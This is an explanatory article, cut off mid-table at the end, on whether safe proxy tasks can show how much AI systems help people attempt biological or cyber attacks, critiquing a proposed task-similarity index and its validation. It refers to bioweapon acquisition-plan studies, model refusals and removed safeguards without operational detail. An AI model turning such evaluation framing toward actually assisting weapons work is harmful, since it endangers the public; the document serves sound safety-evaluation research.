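# Proxy task validity: when a substitute task can show how much AI helps with a harmful one

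## Why uplift is measured on substitute tasks

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. In most such studies, as in a drug trial, researchers randomly assign some participants to work with a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) and others to work without one, then compare the results. Many of these studies concern ordinary work such as programming or customer service. Others concern how much an AI system would help someone who wanted to build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

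Researchers use safer substitute tasks to study how much AI would help someone build a weapon, because nobody tests this by asking people to build one. Suppose two hundred students with no laboratory experience spend a week on a harmless biology exercise. Half have an AI system and web search, and half have web search alone. Fifty of the hundred with AI finish, compared with twenty of the hundred without it. A policy adviser concludes that the system would help a malicious person make a weapon.

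That conclusion depends on several separate claims. The AI system, rather than luck or some other difference between the groups, must have caused the thirty extra completions. Finishing the exercise must reflect the ability the adviser has in mind, such as competence at the laboratory bench. And the effect must carry over from the exercise to weapons work, from student volunteers to people with bad intentions, and from the model in the trial to whatever model is on the market a year later. A well-run trial can come close to settling the first claim, but it gives much weaker support to the others.

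### Uplift as a number

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools. A chatbot that repeats what a person could find with a search engine in ten minutes gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous output from a model, for usually stopping once the harmful text appears and rarely checking what the same testers could have done with ordinary tools.

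They propose the uplift ratio as the main measure:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

In the invented trial, 50% divided by 20% gives U = 2.5. A ratio of 1 means the system didn't help, and a ratio below 1 means people did worse with it than without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for these trials, prefers the term "treatment effect" to "uplift", partly because "treatment effect" does not presuppose an improvement. "Uplift" also has no settled meaning. The UK's AI safety institute ties it to bad actors, while OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model.

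Vaccaro and colleagues like the ratio because it has no units, so readers can compare results across quite different tasks. This is partly fair, but the ratio is unreliable when few people succeed unaided. Suppose the invented exercise were much harder, so that one control participant in a hundred finished it and five in a hundred finished with AI. U would then be 5, double the earlier figure, even though the system added only four successes instead of thirty. One more success in the control group would halve U to 2.5, and one fewer would make the denominator zero and U infinite. In the easier version, one more control success only lowers U from 2.5 to about 2.4.

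*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that 4 of 77 novices with AI completed the core of a laboratory workflow, against 5 of 76 without it. The ratio of the success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised the ratio to about 1.2.

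Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the system has given people an entirely new capability. They are right if nobody can do the task unaided, but a small control group cannot establish that. If 5% of people could do the task unaided, a control group of twenty would have no successes about 36% of the time, and a single success with AI would then look like a new capability.

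A high baseline, by contrast, limits how large U can be. A success rate cannot exceed 100%, so if a quarter of the control group succeeds, U cannot exceed 4. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern, and no AI system could reach that figure on such a task. Because the task's difficulty limits the ratio in this way, a ratio reported without the two success rates is almost impossible to interpret.

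### Why nobody runs the target task

The target task is the real harmful task that someone wants to draw a conclusion about. A proxy task is the safe or partial task that researchers measure instead.

Testing the harmful task itself would be unethical, because a successful experiment would endanger people outside the study who never agreed to take part. The law is also an obstacle, since the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development of biological weapons, and breaking into other people's computers is a crime in most countries. A trial of the full task would also leave behind participants who had learned to do it and a record of which approaches worked, and careful reporting would make that record more useful to an attacker.

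Studies that use proxies can also be hard to publish. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, discussed sixteen uplift studies with the people running them, who expected three to go unpublished for proprietary or security reasons. Published studies often leave out details of method for the same reasons, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how closely the proxy matched the target.

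The participants are also substitutes, because researchers cannot recruit terrorists or criminal hackers. They instead recruit students, professionals or subject experts, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's, and choosing a better task does not reduce that difference.

### Internal, construct and external validity

The terms usually used to analyze such a conclusion come from a textbook on experiments by Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002). A conclusion has internal validity if what the researchers varied caused the difference they observed. If control students in the invented trial secretly use a chatbot on their phones, the gap between the groups shrinks, and the trial understates the AI system's effect.

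Construct validity is how well the people, settings and measures in a study represent the general ideas they are meant to stand for. Students' written records can be a poor measure of laboratory skill, for example, because an AI system that writes fluent records will raise graders' scores even if no student has become better at lab work.

External validity is whether a causal relationship found in one study holds for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes. An effect among undergraduates using one model may disappear among trained microbiologists, or grow with a more capable model.

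Doubts about a proxy task can fall under either of the last two. If the adviser calls the exercise a test of weapons-making ability, the doubt concerns construct validity. If she calls it a biology exercise and then generalises to weapons, the same doubt concerns external validity. Which label she uses makes little difference. Random assignment helps with neither problem and may make external validity worse. Shadish and colleagues give the randomized experiment as their best-known example of a method that often helps internal validity while hampering external validity.

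A fourth kind in their scheme concerns whether the statistics support the claimed effect at all, and specialists disagree about how to judge this in uplift trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a threshold of p < 0.005 for new causal claims, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a gap less than once in 200 trials. Otherwise, it argues, a young field with many ways to analyse its data will fill up with false positives. Vaccaro and colleagues want the usual 0.05, a 95% chance of detecting any effect large enough to matter, and lenient corrections when a study tests several hypotheses, because overlooking a dangerous system is worse than a false alarm. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects such tests altogether, arguing that uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people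 do and that testing for a single yes or no makes no sense.

For a decision about releasing a model, Vaccaro and colleagues' argument seems stronger because the possible harm is so lopsided. But their standard requires large trials, and with success rates as low as those Hong and colleagues observed, the choice of threshold hardly matters because the confidence interval already contains most of the answers under consideration.

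### What practitioners report

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed were about misuse by an attacker. The median study had 110 participants.

The interviewees worried about all three kinds of validity. On construct validity, several doubted that their own tasks were realistic. One, working on a cyber study, said that if the exercise does not resemble the real world, "who cares about the uplift that's given?" Another pointed out that a study can test only a few routes within a misuse scenario, so finding no uplift on one route does not rule it out on the others. Threats to internal validity included control participants who use AI anyway and companies that update a model mid-study without telling the researchers. On external validity, interviewees expected the same people to perform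 differently six months later simply because they would know the tools better.

These remedies often conflict. A long study in a natural setting is more like real use, but it also gives participants more chances to share tips and the company more time to change the model. One interviewee suggested asking experts and decision-makers, before a study begins, how good they think the proxy is and what each possible result would imply about the real world. This seems to take little effort, and it would at least stop people from deciding that the proxy was poor only after seeing a result they disliked.

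The interviews show that people who run these trials regard the inference from proxy to target as unsettled, but not how often any of these problems has distorted a result. Paskov and colleagues recruited some of their sixteen interviewees through other interviewees, fourteen worked at American institutions, and only one came from an AI company.

### Stating the scope, and arguing past it

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to state that step openly. They should define the population they want to learn about and keep it distinct from the people they actually recruited. They should also name the conditions under which the result holds and say where nobody should extrapolate it. The document includes a template for a properly limited claim, and the invented trial fits it like this: among students new to laboratory work, on this biology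 exercise, assignment to this AI system raised completion from 20% to 50%, compared with web search alone, over one week; any wider conclusion requires additional evidence. (A real report would add a confidence interval.)

Written out this way, the adviser's conclusion about weapons has gone. The template is useful for that reason, though nobody has yet tested whether following these guidelines improves research, as the document itself acknowledges. It also leaves the adviser with a problem, because her question was about weapons in the first place. To answer it she needs a further argument that the result transfers. Four such arguments recur:

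- Feature similarity is the argument that a result transfers because proxy and target score alike on a list of rated features, such as the expertise or the time they demand. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a numerical index of this kind, and it depends on having picked the features that govern how much AI helps.
- Step coverage is the argument that a result transfers because the proxy contains the steps that make the target hard. Hong and colleagues chose their laboratory tasks on this principle, and it fails if the hardest step is missing or if the difficulty lies in joining the steps together.
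- Difficulty ordering is the argument that whoever fails an easier proxy will also fail the harder target. It can only reassure, since success on the easier task leaves the harder one open.
- Predictive validation means checking a proxy by seeing whether its results predict results on other tasks that researchers have also measured. The target is never among those tasks, so the last step is still an extrapolation.

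All four are about the task, and none gives a reason to think that students behave like attackers or that next year's model will help as much as this year's. For newer models, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting an equation that predicts uplift from a model's scores on standard tests, so that a cheap test could usually replace a new trial. The idea is sensible, but there is very little data to fit the equation to. Their table of public evaluations on harmful tasks has nine entries, and only five give an uplift ratio.

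## A numerical index of task similarity

If the adviser in the invented trial argued in words that her biology exercise resembles weapons work, the argument would probably be inconclusive, because any two laboratory tasks are alike in some respects and different in others. Vaccaro and colleagues propose calculating similarity instead. Experts rate the proxy and the target on a fixed list of features. A formula turns these ratings into a similarity score, and a curve fitted to past studies turns the score into a probability that the proxy is valid.

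The idea of placing tasks by their rated features comes from research on teams, which has tested it on real data. No such data exist yet for harmful tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call their version an example implementation, leave the choice of features and weights to later experiments, and describe the ratings as hypothetical. A wrong number in the example therefore matters less than it would in a finished method. But the example is detailed enough to recompute, and doing so reveals some problems that real data would not fix.

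### Eighteen ratings for each task

In the example, the proxy is designing a procedure for making a harmless protein, and the target is writing a plan to acquire biological materials with both peaceful and harmful uses. Each task gets 18 ratings between 0 and 1.

| Group | Features, in order | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | complexity, expertise, type of reasoning, time horizon | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.5 |
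| Domain knowledge | programming, chemistry, biology, physics, social engineering (manipulating people), materials | 0.2, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 |
| Resources | tools, breadth of information, coordination, materials | 0.5, 0.6, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6 |
| Risk | detectability, reversibility, potential scale, immediacy | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.8, 0.7 |

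Some of these are hard to rate. Type of reasoning is a category, so it is unclear what a score of 0.8 would mean. Expertise is a quantity, but how much a task requires depends on whether the person has an AI system. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that AI tools can change the nature of the task. A job that requires a trained biologist without AI may require much less training with a good AI assistant. Raters would have to agree on whether they were rating the task with or without AI.

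The target is also an odd choice because it is a document. Vaccaro and colleagues' table of public evaluations includes two studies in which people drafted plans for acquiring bioweapons, so researchers can measure uplift on something very close to this target. The pair is therefore good for testing the index, but it poorly illustrates the problem the index is meant to solve, since a written plan is itself a proxy for carrying the plan out.

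### What the formula computes

The similarity score is

S = Σ(w × p × t) ÷ [Σ(w × p) × Σ(w × t)]

where p and t are the proxy's and the target's ratings on a feature, w is the weight given to that feature, and Σ means adding up over all 18. Vaccaro and colleagues report S = 0.78, calculated with "biosecurity weights above". Their appendix prints no such weights, so a reader cannot reproduce the figure from it.

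Even when every feature has the same weight, S depends on the size of the weights. The 18 products of p and t add up to 5.42, the proxy's ratings to 9.0 and the target's to 10.0. If every weight is 1, S is 5.42 ÷ 90, or about 0.06. If every weight is 1/18, so that the weights add up to one, S is about 1.08. The scores differ because the weights appear once in the numerator and twice in the denominator, so doubling all of them halves the score. Any set of weights can therefore be scaled to produce 0.78.

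Requiring the weights to add up to one would fix the unit, but the score would still have no natural maximum. The proxy scores 1.22 when compared with itself, and the target scores 1.18. A task can also score higher against a different task than against itself. For example, with two equally weighted features, a task rated 0.6 and 0.4 scores 1.04 against itself and 1.20 against a task rated 1 and 0.

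If the weights add up to one, the score falls below 1 only when the two tasks' ratings tend to move in opposite directions, with the proxy high where the target is low. A score of 0.78 would then be a bad result. Splitting all the weight equally among the four risk features gives 0.79, but it seems unlikely that anyone intended that weighting.

The formula is most likely a mistaken version of cosine similarity, a standard measure that treats each list of ratings as an arrow and calculates how closely the two arrows point in the same direction. It divides by the arrows' lengths, so a task compared with itself always scores exactly 1, and changing the unit of the weights doesn't affect the score. With equal weights, the printed ratings score 0.90. The score falls to 0.78 only if each risk feature is weighted almost five times as heavily as each of the other features.

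Cosine similarity would be an improvement, but a score of 0.90 indicates less similarity than it seems to. No rating is negative, so the vectors of ratings all point in broadly similar directions. Even two lists of 18 random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 on average. A reader who takes 0 to mean "unrelated" will therefore overestimate the similarity of almost any pair of tasks.

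Correlation across the features avoids that problem, because it compares each rating with the task's own average and comes out near zero for unrelated lists. Here it is 0.42. But correlation, like cosine similarity, depends on which direction each feature is scored in. If the experts rated "difficulty of detection" instead of detectability and "irreversibility" instead of reversibility, a rating of 0.9 on either feature would become 0.1. Their opinion of the two tasks would be the same, but the correlation would rise from 0.42 to 0.61.

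The average gap between the two ratings avoids this problem. It is 0.19 for the printed pair, compared with about 0.33 for random lists, and it does not change when a scale is renamed. It seems a better starting point than any of the others, although it treats a gap in physics and a gap in expertise as equally serious until someone supplies weights.

### Whether the risk features should count

Most of the difference between the two tasks comes from the four risk features in the last row of the table. On the first 14 features, the average gap is 0.1 and the correlation is 0.95. On the risk features, the average gap is 0.5 and the correlation is almost exactly −1. The proxy is easy to detect and reverse, has little potential scale, and takes effect slowly, while the target is the opposite on all four features.

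These differences make the proxy safe. An ethics board approves the protein exercise because it does not lead to serious harm. If risk features count towards similarity, every improvement in a proxy's safety lowers its score, and the highest-scoring proxy would be too dangerous to run. This suggests leaving risk features out, which would raise the cosine similarity to 0.99.

That goes too far, since some of these features probably change how much an AI system helps.

 

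Reversibility matters, for example, because someone who can undo a mistake can test whatever the AI system suggests, while someone with a single attempt has to know beforehand whether the suggestion is right. Detectability matters too, because a person working in secret cannot ask a supplier or a colleague for help, and so may gain more from a chatbot than a student who can.

A task's harmfulness also affects how the AI system responds, since many models refuse dangerous requests. One cyber researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed more refusals over time from what was nominally the same model. A harmless exercise may trigger no refusals, and it then overstates how much a model with working safeguards would help an attacker. This difference largely disappears if someone has removed the model's safeguards.

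So the sensible rule is to count a risk feature only to the extent that it changes how much AI helps, not how bad the outcome would be. A single rating for "reversibility" mixes the two. Raters would need to score them separately, because adjusting the weight on a combined rating can't separate them.

### From a score to a probability

The next step turns S into a probability that the proxy is valid, using a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes:

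P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + bS))

The parameter a determines the probability when S = 0, and b determines how quickly the probability rises with similarity. Vaccaro and colleagues would estimate both from data. For illustration, they assume a = 0.75 and b = 1.59, and report that S = 0.78 then gives P = 0.88. They conclude that the proxy would probably pass an empirical test.

With these values, almost any proxy would pass. A proxy with zero similarity to its target gets a probability of 0.68, and a perfectly similar one gets 0.91. The probability would fall to one half only if S were −0.47, which is impossible when no rating or weight is negative.

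| How S is calculated | S | P on the illustrative curve |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Printed formula, every weight 1 | 0.06 | 0.70 |
| Printed formula, every weight 1/18 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Correlation across features | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Cosine similarity of two random lists (average) | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The last row shows that a proxy rated at random would do about as well as the proxy in the example. This flaw comes from two assumed numbers, and real data could produce a much steeper curve. With a = −4 and b = 8, for instance, a similarity of 0.78 gives 0.90 and a similarity of zero gives 0.02. Both curves give nearly the same value for the worked example, so its reassuring 0.88 doesn't show whether similarity matters.

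### How the validation would work

Under the protocol for replacing the assumed numbers, researchers assemble a set of proxy–target pairs, measure the uplift ratio U on both tasks in each pair, and compute each pair's similarity. They then calculate the Pearson correlation between the proxy ratios and the target ratios. This correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the two sets of ratios follow a straight line.

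Vaccaro and colleagues set two different pass marks. In the main text, they require an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning proxy results should account for more than a quarter of the variation in target results on pairs not used to fit the prediction. That takes a correlation of at least about 0.5. In the appendix, they require a correlation of only 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation.

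The lower mark may be reasonable, even though it looks weak, because measured uplift is noisy and noise lowers correlations. If half the variation in each set of measured ratios were chance, a perfect underlying correlation would show up as only 0.5, and an underlying correlation of 0.5 as 0.25. A low mark makes sense if researchers know roughly how noisy their trials are and correct for it. Without that correction, they couldn't tell whether a measured correlation of 0.25 came from a poor proxy or from a good one obscured by noise.

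Two studies by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, hint at how large the noise might be. Both had people draft acquisition plans, and the two tasks would get nearly identical ratings on all 18 features. Yet Vaccaro and colleagues' table lists U = 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the study from that model's release document, and U = 1.5 for the same model in the later study. The index does not account for whatever caused the gap, which may have been a difference in graders, participants or scoring.

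The number of participants required is a bigger obstacle. Researchers need about 123 pairs of tasks to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.25 from zero at the usual 5% threshold. They need more pairs to show that the correlation exceeds 0.25. With two trials per pair and 110 participants per trial, the median in Paskov and colleagues' sample, 123 pairs require roughly 27,000 people. For a true correlation of 0.5, the figures fall to 29 pairs and about 6,400 people. Researchers could recruit fewer people by using each task in many pairs, since 17 tasks make 136 pairs. But pairs that share a task are not independent evidence, so the reduction would be smaller than the number of pairs suggests.

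Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested a library of standard tasks to which several organisations contribute, so that none has to pay for all of it. It would suit this protocol well, since having many tasks measured in the same way matters far more here than having any one task measured very well.

Even with the money, two technical problems would remain. One is that extreme uplift ratios have a very large influence on a Pearson correlation. Four pairs with proxy and target ratios of 1 and 1, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, and 2 and 2 have a correlation of zero. Adding a fifth pair in which both ratios are 10 raises the correlation to 0.98. If any ratio is infinite, the correlation can't be calculated.

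The other problem is that the logistic curve requires each pair to be labeled valid or invalid, and the protocol defines validity as a correlation. A single pair gives only one proxy ratio and one target ratio, and a correlation can't be calculated from one point. Researchers could test each pair with several AI systems and correlate the ratios across systems, but that would multiply the number of trials again. An approach that needs fewer trials is to skip the labels. For each pair, researchers would record the factor by which the two ratios differ (2 and 3 differ by a factor of 1.5), then check whether that factor shrinks as similarity rises. This would test the index's underlying claim that more similar tasks show more similar uplift.

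### The target nobody can measure

All of this requires measuring U on the target task. Researchers who need a proxy can't do that, so they have nothing to validate the proxy against. A drug researcher who uses a blood test as a proxy for survival can later check it against how many patients died, but a biosecurity researcher has no comparable result to wait for.

Vaccaro and colleagues' answer to this is to validate on pairs of safe tasks that resemble the dangerous target, with one task in each pair serving as the proxy and the other as the target. They reason that if similarity predicts agreement across many such pairs, it should also predict agreement between a safe task and a dangerous one.

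This is a reasonable test, because if similarity failed to predict uplift even among harmless tasks, there would be little reason to trust it for harmful ones, and the approach could be dropped after fairly little work. A success would be much harder to interpret. Suppose the safe tasks all score between 0 and 0.3 on potential scale, because no ethics board would approve anything higher, and the target scores 0.8. The data would then show how uplift behaves between 0 and 0.3, but they would be equally consistent with uplift following the same pattern up to 0.8 and with it collapsing at 0.5 because the AI system starts refusing. More trials with safe tasks would make the estimate below 0.3 more precise but would not show which of these happens.

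The extension therefore assumes that whatever separates dangerous tasks from safe ones has no effect on uplift beyond what the other features account for. Researchers can test parts of this assumption. For example, they could give people a harmless task that a model has been trained to refuse and measure how far uplift falls. They could also require one group of participants to work in secret, without consulting anyone. Each experiment would extend the range of conditions studied without making the task more dangerous, which seems a better use of participants than testing another twenty ordinary pairs.

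### A perfect correlation with the wrong answer

Suppose researchers could measure the target and had three pairs of proxy and target tasks. The proxy ratios (U) are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and the target ratios are 2, 4 and 6. Each target ratio equals ten times its proxy ratio minus eight, so the correlation is exactly 1 and the proxies would pass any correlation threshold.

The proxies are also dangerously misleading, because the third target exceeds the example threshold of U ≥ 5 while its proxy shows only a 40% improvement. If three other proxies come out at 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 and their targets at 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0, the correlation is −1. By that measure these proxies fail completely, even though each is within 0.2 of its target.

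Correlation is the right measure for some purposes. A laboratory with ten models and money for one large trial needs only a correct ranking to choose which model to test first. A release decision depends on how much the model helps with the harmful task, which a ranking doesn't show. A related problem occurs in medicine, where a marker can correlate with outcomes across patients even though treatments' effects on the marker don't predict their effects on outcomes across trials.

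The usual remedy is to fit an equation that converts proxy ratios into target ratios and judge it by the size of its errors. The main text's out-of-sample standard partly does this, since predictions at the wrong level have large errors on new pairs. In the three-pair example, a new proxy ratio of 1.3 would predict a target ratio of 5. But the equation is so steep that if the true proxy ratio were 1.2, a difference well within the noise of most trials, the prediction would fall to 4 and the model would drop below the threshold. The equation would also be fitted to safe pairs, so it might not hold for a dangerous target.

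### Uplift depends on more than the task

A task's uplift ratio can change even if all its ratings stay the same, because the ratio also depends on the people, the AI system, the control group and the scoring.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* offers the clearest evidence. In this experiment, 758 management consultants worked with or without GPT-4, the most capable model available to the researchers in June 2023. On one set of tasks, the average quality score rose from 4.38 without AI to 5.68 with it, an uplift ratio of about 1.3. The researchers chose another task, a business problem, because they expected AI to do badly at it. On that task, the share of correct answers fell from 84% to 71%, a ratio of about 0.85. Senior consultants had designed both kinds of task to resemble their colleagues' normal work, and the paper argues that when two tasks seem equally difficult to people,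 AI may be able to do one but not the other.

This is a problem for an index built on experts' ratings, because complexity, expertise and time horizon are judgements about what a task demands of a person, and GPT-4's weaknesses did not follow those demands. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, since the researchers picked the second task to produce it. Consultants also did not rate the two kinds of task on a list like the one above, and the results don't show where today's models go wrong. But they do establish that AI can improve performance on one task and worsen it on another that looks similar to the professionals who do both.

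In the same experiment, graders also scored how coherent the answers to the business problem were, and that score rose from 5.86 to 6.90 with AI. So the same task, done by the same consultants with the same model, has an uplift ratio of 1.18 if researchers score coherence and 0.85 if they score correctness, and no single rating of the task could predict both.

How much AI helps also depends on who uses it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, that organised groups can turn information into practical capacity by pooling skills, and that states may gain less in relative terms because they are already highly capable. It also says that researchers should not directly compare uplift estimates from written tests, computer-based analyses and laboratory work. Dividing one score by another removes the units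 but does not correct for differences in how the scores were produced.

Differences between control groups add to the difficulty. According to Paskov and colleagues, some studies limit the control group to basic internet search, while others let it consult human experts or use other software. If the proxy trial used the first kind of control group and the target trial used the second, their ratios would differ even if the tasks were identical.

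Vaccaro and colleagues could respond by adding features for the user, the model, the control condition and the scoring. The index would then reflect more accurately what an uplift ratio measures. But researchers would have to estimate more weights from the same small number of studies, and they might have to re-estimate them for each generation of models.

### Proposed repairs

Vaccaro and colleagues list several ways to improve the index, including learning the weights from data. Their formula for this picks the weights that maximise the number of pairs whose measured uplift ratios reach the minimum correlation. But the measured ratios come from trials and do not depend on the weights, so every set of weights gets the same total and the formula cannot choose between them. A workable version would pick the weights that make similarity best predict how closely two ratios agree, then check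 them on held-out pairs. This check is essential because, with 18 weights and a few dozen pairs, some combination will look good by luck, and at present not even a few dozen pairs are available.

A language model could also be used to compare descriptions of the tasks. It converts each description into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The index would then combine the experts' score with the embedding score. This method is inexpensive and consistent, and it could catch similarities missing from the list of 18. But a description may leave out whatever makes the task hard. "Plan a laboratory experiment" and "carry out a laboratory experiment" are close in meaning, but the help a chatbot can give with each may be very different. The combined index would need the same validation as the original.

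A third extension compares sets of tasks. A real attack has many stages, so several proxies together may represent it better than any one of them. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest averaging the similarity of every proxy with every target, but this can favour vague proxies over specialised ones. Suppose a target has two stages, and each of two proxies matches a different stage perfectly but doesn't resemble the other at all. The four similarities are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.5. Two vague proxies that each score 0.6 against both stages would average 0.6. It would be better to find the closest proxy for each stage and report the lowest of these similarities, which gives 1 for the specialised pair and 0.6 for the vague one. That rule would also reveal a stage with no good proxy, which an average can hide.

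A short open review on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on papers before journals publish them, raises a related concern about stages, that a model may help with a harmful project through many small requests that look innocent. The reviewer asks for studies of planning and debugging over days or weeks. An index that rates whole tasks cannot represent this kind of help, since each request might closely resemble ordinary work. The review praises the framework's "mathematically rigorous" structure but does not examine the formulas.

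The most promising proposal comes from Vaccaro and colleagues and doesn't involve a similarity score. They argue that researchers should develop causal theories of whether AI supplies information people lack, speeds up what they could already do, or suggests approaches they would not have considered, and of how people fit its answers into their work. Safe experiments can test the predictions of such theories. For example, if AI helps novices mainly by supplying facts, giving the control group a good handbook should remove most of the uplift, and tasks whose difficulty lies in manual skill should show little uplift, however closely their subject matter matches that of the harmful task. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends separate measurements of finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure, which would help test these theories.

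If a theory passed those tests, the adviser could use it to decide which features to weight and which to ignore. She would still need to know something about the target task, such as how often novices fail because they lack facts, but biologists can discuss that without anyone attempting the task. That question is much narrower than whether two tasks are 78% alike. The theory could also become outdated if a new model helped in a way that older ones did not.

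## Predicting results on new tasks from task features

The best evidence that a task's features can predict the result of an experiment comes from research on teams. In *The Task Space*, Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) measured how much better groups did than individuals on 15 tasks, fitted a model that predicts this advantage from rated features of the tasks, and checked the model on five new tasks. The model predicted the groups' advantage much better than the categories team researchers usually sort tasks into.

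This is the approach behind Vaccaro and colleagues' 18-feature index, except that Hu and colleagues used the results to determine which features mattered, so they did not need a single score for how similar two tasks are.

### How a task becomes a point

Researchers have disagreed for decades about when groups outperform individuals, partly because most experiments use one or a few tasks and have no common scale for comparing them. Hu and colleagues reviewed 15 schemes for classifying tasks and found that they often conflict. For example, Joseph McGrath's 1984 scheme puts crosswords and algebra problems in the same category because both have correct answers, while a 1999 scheme by Zigurs and colleagues separates them because a crossword clue leaves some doubt about which word fits.

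Instead of choosing a scheme, Hu and colleagues turned the ideas behind five of them into 24 questions. Is there an objectively correct solution? Can group members usefully work on separate parts? What fraction of the effort is creative thinking? They then collected 102 tasks from published papers and recruited 121 raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The raters had to pass a test before answering 23 of the questions, and each task received about 23 ratings on average. (The researchers answered the remaining question, about whether group members pursue different goals, themselves.)

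Averaging the answers gives each task 24 numbers between 0 and 1, which serve as its coordinates in a 24-dimensional space. Hu and colleagues call this space the Task Space, and the 102 rated tasks the Task Map.

Twenty of the questions had yes-or-no answers, so a rating of 0.8 means that four in five raters said yes. A rating of 0.5 is harder to interpret, because the task may have the feature to some degree or the raters may have understood the question differently. Small gaps between ratings also mean little, since the standard error is about 0.1 when 23 raters split almost evenly.

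The ratings describe a task class, which is a general type of task defined by its materials and goal. Assigning students to rooms under a set of rules is a task class. One task instance in that class might have a few students and one rule, and another might have dozens of each. The incentives, the available tools and how people do the work are also part of the instance.

Hu and colleagues rated only classes, because instances vary in too many ways to describe, and they added complexity to their model separately. Rating only classes is reasonable for short laboratory games, but it would leave out much of what matters for uplift. An attacker's need for secrecy, equipment, number of attempts and access to an AI system are all features of the instance.

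### Groups against individuals

For the experiment, Hu and colleagues chose 20 varied tasks from the map, including typing, unscrambling words, moral reasoning and the arcade game Whac-a-Mole. They built each task at three levels of complexity and randomly assigned 1,231 people to work alone, in groups of three or in groups of six. This gave 180 conditions. Each person or group worked through five tasks, with a practice round and three graded rounds on each, and the experiment produced 5,972 observations.

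The outcome was group advantage, the score of a group that works together divided by a score from the same number of people working separately. To get the second score, the researchers drew random sets of people who had worked alone on the same version of the task. Group advantage is strong if the group beats the best person in such a set, and weak if it beats a randomly chosen member.

Suppose three people working alone score 10, 12 and 20, and a group of three scores 18. The group's score is 1.29 times the average individual score of 14, so the group has a weak advantage. It is only 0.9 times the best individual score, so the group has no strong advantage.

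The choice of comparison also mattered a lot in the real data. Groups beat a random individual on 19 of the 20 tasks and in 93% of the conditions, but they beat the best individual on only five tasks and in 26% of conditions. Compared with the best individual, groups did anywhere from three times worse to 60% better, depending on the task and its setting.

Researchers who studied only one of these tasks could have reached very different conclusions depending on which one they chose. The Computational Social Science Lab at the University of Pennsylvania describes an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers that used only the room-assignment task. In that experiment, groups were more efficient than even the most efficient individuals when the task was complex, but not when it was simple. Hu and colleagues again found that group advantage rose with complexity on room assignment, this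 time using the weak measure. On Whac-a-Mole, however, it fell as complexity rose. Similarly, an adviser who sees AI help more as one biology exercise gets harder should hesitate to conclude that AI helps more on harder tasks in general.

### Why the usual categories failed

Sorting tasks into categories mostly didn't help predict results on new tasks. For example, McGrath's scheme puts Word Construction, in which people make words from letters, in the same category as Advertisement Writing because both involve generating ideas. But groups beat their best individual only on Word Construction.

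Hu and colleagues explain the difference by how easily people can check an answer. Anyone can see whether a string of letters is an English word, so each member of a group can produce as many words as possible. A slogan's appeal is a matter of opinion, and groups spent their time discussing it. The two tasks have similar ratings for creativity but very different ratings for whether anyone can show that an answer is correct.

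This explanation is plausible, but Hu and colleagues proposed it after seeing the results, and the tasks differ in other ways too. They acknowledge that they assigned people to tasks and did not vary the features independently. Researchers could test the explanation directly and fairly easily by giving some of the groups writing advertisements a tool that immediately scores each slogan, then seeing whether a strong advantage appears.

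Results within a McGrath category varied almost as much as results overall, and the categories did not significantly narrow the spread in any of six statistical tests. Two tests came close to significance (p = 0.06 and 0.07), and a modest effect would be easy to miss with 20 tasks. A useful category should also help predict results on a new task, which the experiment tested separately.

### The five unseen tasks

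Hu and colleagues ran the experiment in three waves of ten, five and five tasks. They fitted their models to the first two waves and tested them on the third. Their main model was an elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks the influence of features that add little. The shrinking was necessary because the model also included combinations of features. The 24 features form 276 pairs, and there were only 15 tasks to learn from.

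They measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between prediction and result. Lower is better, and large misses count heavily. All the models except the last in the table also used group size and task complexity as inputs.

| Information about the task | Error, strong advantage | Error, weak advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 rated features | 0.28 | 0.58 |
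| Only the features based on McGrath's scheme | 0.31 | 0.76 |
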